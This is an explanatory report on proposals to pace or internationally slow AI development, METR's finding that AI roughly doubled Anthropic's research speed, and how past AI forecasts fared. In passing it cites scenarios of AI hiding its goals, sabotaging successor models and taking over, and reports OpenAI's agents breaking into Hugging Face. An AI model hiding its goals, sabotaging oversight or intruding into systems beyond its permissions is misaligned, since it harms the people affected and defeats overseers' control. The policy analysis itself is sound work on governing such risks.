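In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a story about what it thinks should happen. Under what the group calls Plan A, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the story's authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

The story gives the US government unusual wisdom but has everyone else, including China, behave as they normally would. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the steps:

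1. In the late 2020s, after several frightening incidents, the US proposes joint regulation of AI. China accepts because it has similar fears and because, as the country behind, it would gain from an enforced tie.
2. The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a handful of companies can design or make them, and inspectors from both sides check that they sell only to licensed buyers.
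3. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The group estimates that they would find 98.5%.
4. They move those chips to licensed data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.
5. In the early 2030s, companies train better AI under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. People everywhere can use the results.
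6. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that matches the top human geniuses, keep it confined and closely watched, and use it to work on alignment.
7. Around 2040, once they trust the AI, they give it the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

Even in this "slowdown" world, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

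The plan does not try to stop AI forever, because its authors doubt that any agreement would last. *Introducing Plan A* cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the US let expire in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. The missing 1.5% of chips also limits how long an agreement could hold AI back. The group calculates that a country secretly training AI on those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

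This depends heavily on how fast software improves. The hidden chips are about a sixty-seventh of the total, so better methods would have to make them 67 times as productive to match everything the two countries had at the start. That is about six doublings, which would take roughly six years if software efficiency doubled every year, or ten years if each doubling took about 20 months. (A dangerous system might need more than the starting total, which would add time.) A small secret project would probably improve its software slowly by itself, but Plan A also calls for companies to publish all AI research, partly so that each side can check on the other, and a secret project could read it.

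### Pacing American companies first

An agreement with China may be years away, so in August the group suggested what the US could do alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, and recommends starting with the simplest and choosing only one of the second and third:

- Pause work on better models for a while, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
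- Require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Let companies use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors, with the same access as employees, judge whether each company is below it.

The second option would leave 5% of compute for making AI more capable. The group assumes that useful discoveries from the safety research would be worth another 5%. If a company had been spending half its compute on research and training, its effective share would fall to 10%, a fivefold cut. By the equal-weight formula that Cotra used, human researchers working as before would make discoveries at about 45% of the old rate. If AI did the research, the rate would fall to 20%, because AI researchers need the same chips as the experiments.

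The publication rule is useful because inspectors can't reliably tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and much research is both. If a company has to publish everything it does with that 25%, it gains little by cheating, because it would pay for discoveries that its competitors get free.

The nine-month rule has almost no effect if progress is slow and a very large effect in a take-off. When AI is improving ten times as fast as it used to, a nine-month-old model is as outdated as a seven-and-a-half-year-old model would have been before. People who don't believe in a take-off could therefore support the rule, since they would expect it to have little downside. The rule also gives companies more time before an AI capable of sabotaging its successor has an opportunity to do so.

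The group prefers the risk limit in principle, because it would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for going slowly. In its example, assessors judge that a full-speed take-off would last 18 months from the Automated Coder milestone to TED-AI and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, a 40% risk works out at roughly 1% per company per month. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

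A fixed monthly limit on risk could permit more total danger in a slower take-off. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If pacing stretched the same stage to 30 months and the companies used their whole allowance, the total would be about 60%. Regulators would therefore have to tighten the monthly limit as the process lengthened or set a limit for the whole period.

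The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI can replace all of a company's programmers. In August its members disagreed about whether to start at once, but all of them wanted trials of milder measures. They estimate that America acting alone could gain about a year, and that an international agreement could gain years or even decades. If TED-AI would otherwise arrive in July 2027, an extra year would move it to mid-2028, still well before the forecast ends in 2029. Moving it past the end of the decade would probably require an agreement with China.

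### What the stories can't show

Placed side by side, the stories seem to make a strong case for governance:

| Story | Most capable AI | Safety and access | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Superintelligence in December 2027 | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | The AIs |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Superintelligence in April 2028 | AI obeys; the public gets a smaller version | 10 to 20 executives and officials |
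| Take-Off | Better than experts from 2029 | AI hides its goals; the public gets models about six months behind | A US partnership, and increasingly the AI |
| Augmented Growth | Like an average person by 2030 | Mostly safe; wide use, with some limits on the best systems | Several US companies under government pressure |
| Plan A | Top human level in the mid-2030s | AI stays in audited data centres; people everywhere can use it | The US and China, with aligned AI taking over some powers in 2040 |

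The two worlds with the most cooperation also have the least capable AI in 2030, and the table fits three explanations for this. Governance might be the reason, as it is in Plan A. Slow progress might also give governments time to cooperate, while a sudden lead makes each side afraid to stop. This happens in "Take-Off", where even a small advantage could leave an opponent defenceless. Accidents can also lead to both safety and cooperation, as they do in "Augmented Growth".

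Building scenarios by morphological analysis makes this worse. The method removes combinations that the experts find implausible, so any pattern in the remaining scenarios partly reflects what they already believed. None of the five British scenarios combines a take-off with strong cooperation, so officials won't find an example that tests whether international standards would hold up against AI that outperforms every expert.

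*AI 2027* comes closest to an experiment, because its two endings differ at the start only in the vote on whether to slow down. However, the race ending describes what seemed most plausible, while the slowdown ending describes what seemed most likely to keep humans in control. A footnote says the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome. *AI 2027* also calls that ending "not a recommendation" and rejects many of the choices in both endings. The comparison shows that a vote could matter, through a mechanism readers can follow and criticize, but it can't show how often a vote to slow down would end well.

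Stories are better at exposing gaps in a plan. A Lawfare podcast with Kokotajlo discusses this use as "scenario scrutiny", which means working through in detail how a proposal would operate. For example, someone writing a scenario in which two rivals audit each other's data centres has to specify who would find hidden chips. A model can be more useful than a story for estimating dates. The AI Futures Project ran its compute limits and its nine-month rule through its own forecasting model, and found that the compute limits cause more of their delay early, when AI is less capable, while the nine-month rule causes more of its delay late. The results depend on all of the model's doubtful assumptions, but only the policy changed between runs. Nobody has a comparable model for predicting whether the extra time would make AI safe, or who would end up controlling it.

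There are few real cases of AI developers slowing down. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training its own models, Axios reports. This shows that a company can stop when it is frightened enough, but not that anyone can hold three companies, or two countries, to a slow pace for years.

### How slowing down could backfire

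The most common objection is that rules bind only the developers who obey them. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the lead passes to companies that American regulators can't inspect. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead because it spends October building a weaker model, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has caught up by December.

In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project replies that the US could delay briefly without losing its lead. It puts that lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American work stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If China got close, the US could speed up again. The group also points out that American companies can't yet keep out a determned foreign intelligence service, so if they raced to build a superhuman model, China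 might steal it soon afterwards. A pause to improve security could even lengthen the lead.

This is a decent argument for a delay of a few months but a weaker one for a full year, because someone would have to notice that China was catching up, persuade the government to lift the rules and restart research before the lead was gone. The estimate of a year could also be wrong, and nobody would find out until they had tried the delay.

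Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, dispute the related claim that the US must race because it could never be sure China had slowed down too. As their title suggests, they think the obstacle is political. A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban developing superintelligence until people can do it safely. It acknowledges that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It accepts these drawbacks on the grounds that racing is even more dangerous, which is reasonable only for someone who shares its view of the risk.

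Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI down. To enforce a limit, a state needs to know where the chips are and be able to stop people using them, and a leader who wanted to monopolize AI would need the same abilities. In the slowdown ending, the law that lets the President protect America's lead also puts half the world's AI compute under one committee, some of whose members fantasize about taking over the world. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether to centralize, but warns that a careless state-backed project could harm national security more than leaving development to the companies would.

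Defenders of pacing have tried to design policies that avoid this. Fixed shares of compute apply to every company equally, so a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes. Judgments about risk are much easier to manipulate, as the AI Futures Project concedes about its own preferred option. Plan A keeps several companies in business and gives people in every country access to the results. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politics would allow this. He argued that a government that really believed superintelligence was close and extremely dangerous would probably take over the companies, and that the legal tools to do so already exist.

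That objection is hard to answer, but it also applies to an unregulated race. In "Take-Off", power becomes concentrated in an American partnership without any slowdown. In the race ending, companies and officials gradually hand power to the AI. A critic of pacing therefore needs to show that pacing would concentrate power more than an unregulated race would.

Some critics, such as the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, worry more that slowing AI could delay economic and scientific gains. The institute also calls "pacing" a vague term that could cover many different policies. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Under its version of pacing, companies would move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, and AI might still improve much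 faster than it does today. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes similar proposals but says it is unclear whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, given how badly governments might do it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, respond to the same uncertainty by arguing that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This precaution imposes little burden and leaves time to act if the need becomes clear slowly. In a take-off lasting a few months, however, the chance to act might pass while the government was still debating the evidence.

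Much of the public argument about regulation concerns how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin distinguishes rules on use from rules on developing more capable systems. He accepts that rules on use are feasible and already under way, but has doubts about rules on development. A country could strictly regulate the use of AI in hospitals without having any influence over when superintelligence arrives.

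A long agreement would also leave a dangerous stockpile of computing power. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year while a treaty limited its use for research, it would be almost 100 times as large after five years. If the treaty then collapsed, companies could use all of it for research at once, and the take-off might be faster than the one the treaty had prevented. Plan A proposes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the two countries arrange for each side's chips to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. This would work only if each government believed the other would let the destruction happen.

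## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The plans for pacing AI are much more urgent if AI is already speeding up its own development. The strongest public evidence of a speed-up is METR's November 5, 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. A month earlier, Google DeepMind, whose programmers also rely heavily on AI, had reported no significant speed-up.

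### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, starting on August 12, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes forecasts of a future model's performance. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not use those models or ask to.

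METR is funded by donations and took no fee, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. A finding of rapid progress might please investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred.

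METR disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Where "about twice" comes from

The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A model that Anthropic never released is dated from the day most employees could start using it.

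The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the noise in each model's score. Any such index also needs an assumption about how test difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would have drawn little attention. The problem will get worse because Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the tests, so comparisons between the newest models depend on the few tests that are still hard.

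When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the pooled figure a poor guide to Anthropic.

Based on the benchmarks and other evidence, most of METR's team settled on about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks. How far this extends to work without clear answers is unknown. The result does not look like wishful thinking. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

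### How METR credited AI with most of it

METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI partly because it was confident that training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, had not started growing faster. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%.

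Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had other reasons for its 80% figure, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them, so outsiders can't reconstruct how METR reached it.

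AI's contribution is more uncertain than the overall speed-up, because AI's share of that speed-up is also uncertain. Suppose the 80% figure means AI's share of the extra speed. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. If the true speed-up is 1.3 and AI caused just over half of it, AI has raised the rate by only about 15%. If the speed-up is 3 and the 80% is right, AI has raised the rate to 2.6 times the old one. All three cases are consistent with METR's published judgments.

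So far, AI has sped up AI research mostly by helping people work faster. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the first version of his response, Davidson counted this as evidence against his worry about algorithms that work only at a larger scale. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. The finding also covers only a third of the period to the end of 2029, and sceptics expect most of the shortages of power and chips to come later.

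### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential details that could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

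The hidden evidence is not necessarily conclusive. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its private argument is stronger than the public one, which is only the part it was allowed to make. METR may well believe this, since it calls the hidden evidence the most informative. But it also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers also can't tell which way the redactions bias the picture, because a rival would want to know about failed ideas as well as a brilliant new training method.

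Earlier, in August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

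In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for that policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. The findings of an outside team that had no fee at stake and did not expect its conclusion are far better evidence than a company's word. But they are still one team's judgment, and METR itself points out that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

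### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The best rival explanation comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that discussed the METR report when it came out. The acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025. Its slope then suddenly doubled, much as OpenAI's had, with a roughly straight line before and after.

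Anthropic's acceleration may not be due to coding agents. Nobody credits them with OpenAI's, because in 2024 they weren't good enough. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did and got the same benefit. In that case, each company has had the same one-time speed-up, and the two don't amount to separate accelerations of the industry.

This is a serious objection, and METR's confidence about training compute doesn't answer it. A company can put more of its compute into reinforcement learning without its total growing any faster. METR had data on compute for each kind of training, so it could look into this, but the public can't. METR also partly concedes the objection by saying that other factors mattered in late 2025. The remaining dispute is over why progress was still fast a year later. METR thinks AI had largely taken over as the cause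 by then, whereas OpenAI's experience suggests that a new training method can keep progress fast for a long time without help from AI.

Another sceptical explanation is that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos, its large model of spring 2026, and has otherwise improved at the normal rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support this, but the unreleased models score too high to fit it. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The acceleration would then be real but smaller than the headline estimate.

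### OpenAI and Google DeepMind count different things

OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. These figures are a much better measure of the labour agents can do than of how much they speed up research progress. Suppose that such tasks take up a quarter of a researcher's week, and that handing them to an agent takes no time. At a 23% success rate, agents save the researcher about 6% of the week, and at 46%, almost 12%. Doubling the success rate would then make the researcher only about 7% more productive than in March. The benefit is larger if agents also do shorter and longer tasks, or if researchers start attempting things they would never have had time for.

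The tasks people give agents also change. People learn what agents are good at, which raises the success rate, but they also start delegating more ambitious tasks, which lowers it.

Other OpenAI figures measure inputs to research. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. In September the company said it was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in its research organization. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this counts how long agents run, even when they achieve nothing. OpenAI also warned in September that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

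Google DeepMind's evidence is more like METR's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026), the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

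About six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. AI could be contributing a great deal to a trend that looks steady, because ideas get harder to find. A faster release schedule doesn't show that progress has sped up, since a company can release models more often with a smaller improvement in each. A measured index is better evidence of whether progress has sped up than a remark in an interview.

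| Company | Main figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as assessed by METR | Scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before | Rate of improvement in models |
| OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23% | Work that agents finish without help |
| Google DeepMind | Steady rise in its capability index | Rate of improvement in models |

The three companies are therefore measuring different things, and only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's figures can contradict each other. They do seem to, but the two companies use different indexes, and each result also depends on how good the company's own internal agents are. OpenAI's November report also includes an "OpenAI ECI", so all three now track an index of this sort. It would help if they ran the same tests on their internal models and published the dates.

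### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them with their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

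The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and may not hold for AI today. METR tried to update the finding with a second trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The second trial failed, and it showed that control groups become harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed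 none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran an agent in the background while they worked on something else, so nobody could say how long the task had taken. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its data showed, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

METR then returned to self-reports, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed and value, which such surveys usually mix up (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for how much more valuable their work was were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved two days, but if the dashboard doesn't matter much, the project has gained very little.

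Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the questions about value. METR could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. METR advises AI companies to ask managers, or people who study productivity, to estimate the gains instead of asking workers about their own.

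Anthropic's polls had these weaknesses and others. In February its researchers put their gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at twofold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an average of fourfold for Mythos. By October, staff voting with emoji on Slack put the gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold. METR (2026) had already criticized the company's use of such a survey in May, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

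In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes the fourfold figure literally, as Cotra does with her tenfold one, and asks whether Anthropic would swap all its AI tools for staff who worked four times as fast. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. Todd reports that Greenblatt's own estimate was about 1.6 times.

The rise from two to four to twelve is not clearly more trustworthy than any one of the numbers. A constant exaggeration would cancel out, but the groups and the questions changed between polls, and people may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

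### From eight times the code to less than twice the research

Records of what people produce don't rely on memory, but it takes several steps of inference to draw conclusions about research from them. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure could imply (Kwa, 2026).

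Suppose that researchers now produce eight times as much code, that they used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps only with coding. In the Cobb-Douglas model, which Cotra also used, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work, because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding far faster for them to produce eight times as much, and the hours they saved went into thinking and planning. Over a wide range of assumptions, Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

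Code quality matters more. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task, by a rough central estimate. If that applies at Anthropic, code output adjusted for the extra lines has risen only 4.4-fold. Adjusting also for AI helping less with the most important code reduces the gain per researcher to about twofold.

Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, the researcher uplift of 2.8 from writing eight times as much code multiplies the pace of research by 2.8^0.55, or just under 1.8. The figure would be lower if the amount of code were discounted for wordiness.

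Applying the same formula to the twelvefold poll result implies that research is almost four times as fast, which is more than Cotra infers for Anthropic's software progress. The gap may exist because the easy ideas are running out, as she argues, or because poll respondents exaggerated, and the public evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What to watch in 2027

At the moment, it is hard to tell a lasting increase in speed from the start of a compounding loop. According to dprkay, METR's current trend is about 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table extends the current trend from October 2026 in three ways. The doubling in the last row is an illustration, not a forecast.

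| What happens next | Gain after six months | Gain after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old rate | 8 points | 15 points |
| Progress stays at the current rate | 15 points | 29 points |
| The rate doubles over the year | 17 points | 42 points |

By April 2027 it should be fairly clear whether the acceleration was temporary. Telling a steady fast rate from a compounding one will take longer, because the last two rows differ by less than three points after six months, and dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal and public models with the same date. By October the difference should be about 13 points, if Anthropic still has tests hard enough to measure it.

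A single excellent model would be weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Todd suggested in the spring that Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, since it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months. He proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, which is still a good test.

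Progress at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could better distinguish these explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI has already had its acceleration from reasoning training and should not get another. If AI labour is now driving progress, the trend at each company should steepen as its agents reach the level that Anthropic's had in 2026, whatever training methods it uses. A second doubling at OpenAI would be hard to explain as catching up. Steady trends at both companies through 2027, with agents that good, would be strong evidence against METR's 80%.

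Some of Todd's other indicators, such as the price of renting AI chips, are harder to interpret. That price had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. It should keep rising if AI workers become valuable enough to compete with other uses of chips, but it would also rise if millions more people wanted chatbots.

Taking AI away from some researchers would give more direct evidence. METR has suggested a version of its survey in which randomly chosen participants would actually lose their AI tools for a month. An AI company could do the same with whole research teams and compare what they discovered with and without AI. If the staff polls are anywhere near right, the teams without AI would lose a lot of research progress.

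## How well earlier forecasts have done

Many predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by even more. People who expected AI to upend jobs or public opinion by now were mostly too early.

### Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts that could later be checked against events. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel also includes 60 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. Economists, computer scientists, policy researchers and industry staff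 gave much the same forecasts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. Two of the questions concern FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
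| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, the average in every group well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |

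Todd was one of the optimists, but he did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. In LEAP's first results, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public thought AI would nearly complete the test by the end of 2030. The typical forecast for work is odd because it implied no growth, as AI already assisted about 4.1% of American work hours in November 2024.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had caught up by the spring of 2026, though. The time-horizon forecasts in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The median superforecaster in that survey expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks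 at 80% success in 2028, two years before the median expert and nine years before the public.

Even 2028 looks late for an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% one, it will rise from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours by about February 2027 on the slowest of METR's trends (doubling every 196 days).

### Forecasters who got the benchmarks right

Some people predicted the AI progress of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Most found the survey through X or a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

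| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
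| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group of 421 has a very good record on benchmarks. Eight months later, with much more information, Todd predicted a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than the group had predicted for the end of 2025, and most LEAP forecasters predicted a lower score still. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends partly on which forecasters one asks. Enthusiasm doesn't fully explain the difference, because people in the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

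The revenue forecast was too low mainly because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple. It grew about 4.8-fold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the right one would still have produced only $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue.

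An older tournament supports Todd's view of superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate technology and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and specialists gave it 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

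Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the group's median forecast did not beat the trend rule. This is encouraging for extrapolating trends, but many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, and simple rules do well on such questions. The same forecasters were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology.

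### A problem for 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at the top AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Williams reported that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, that November.

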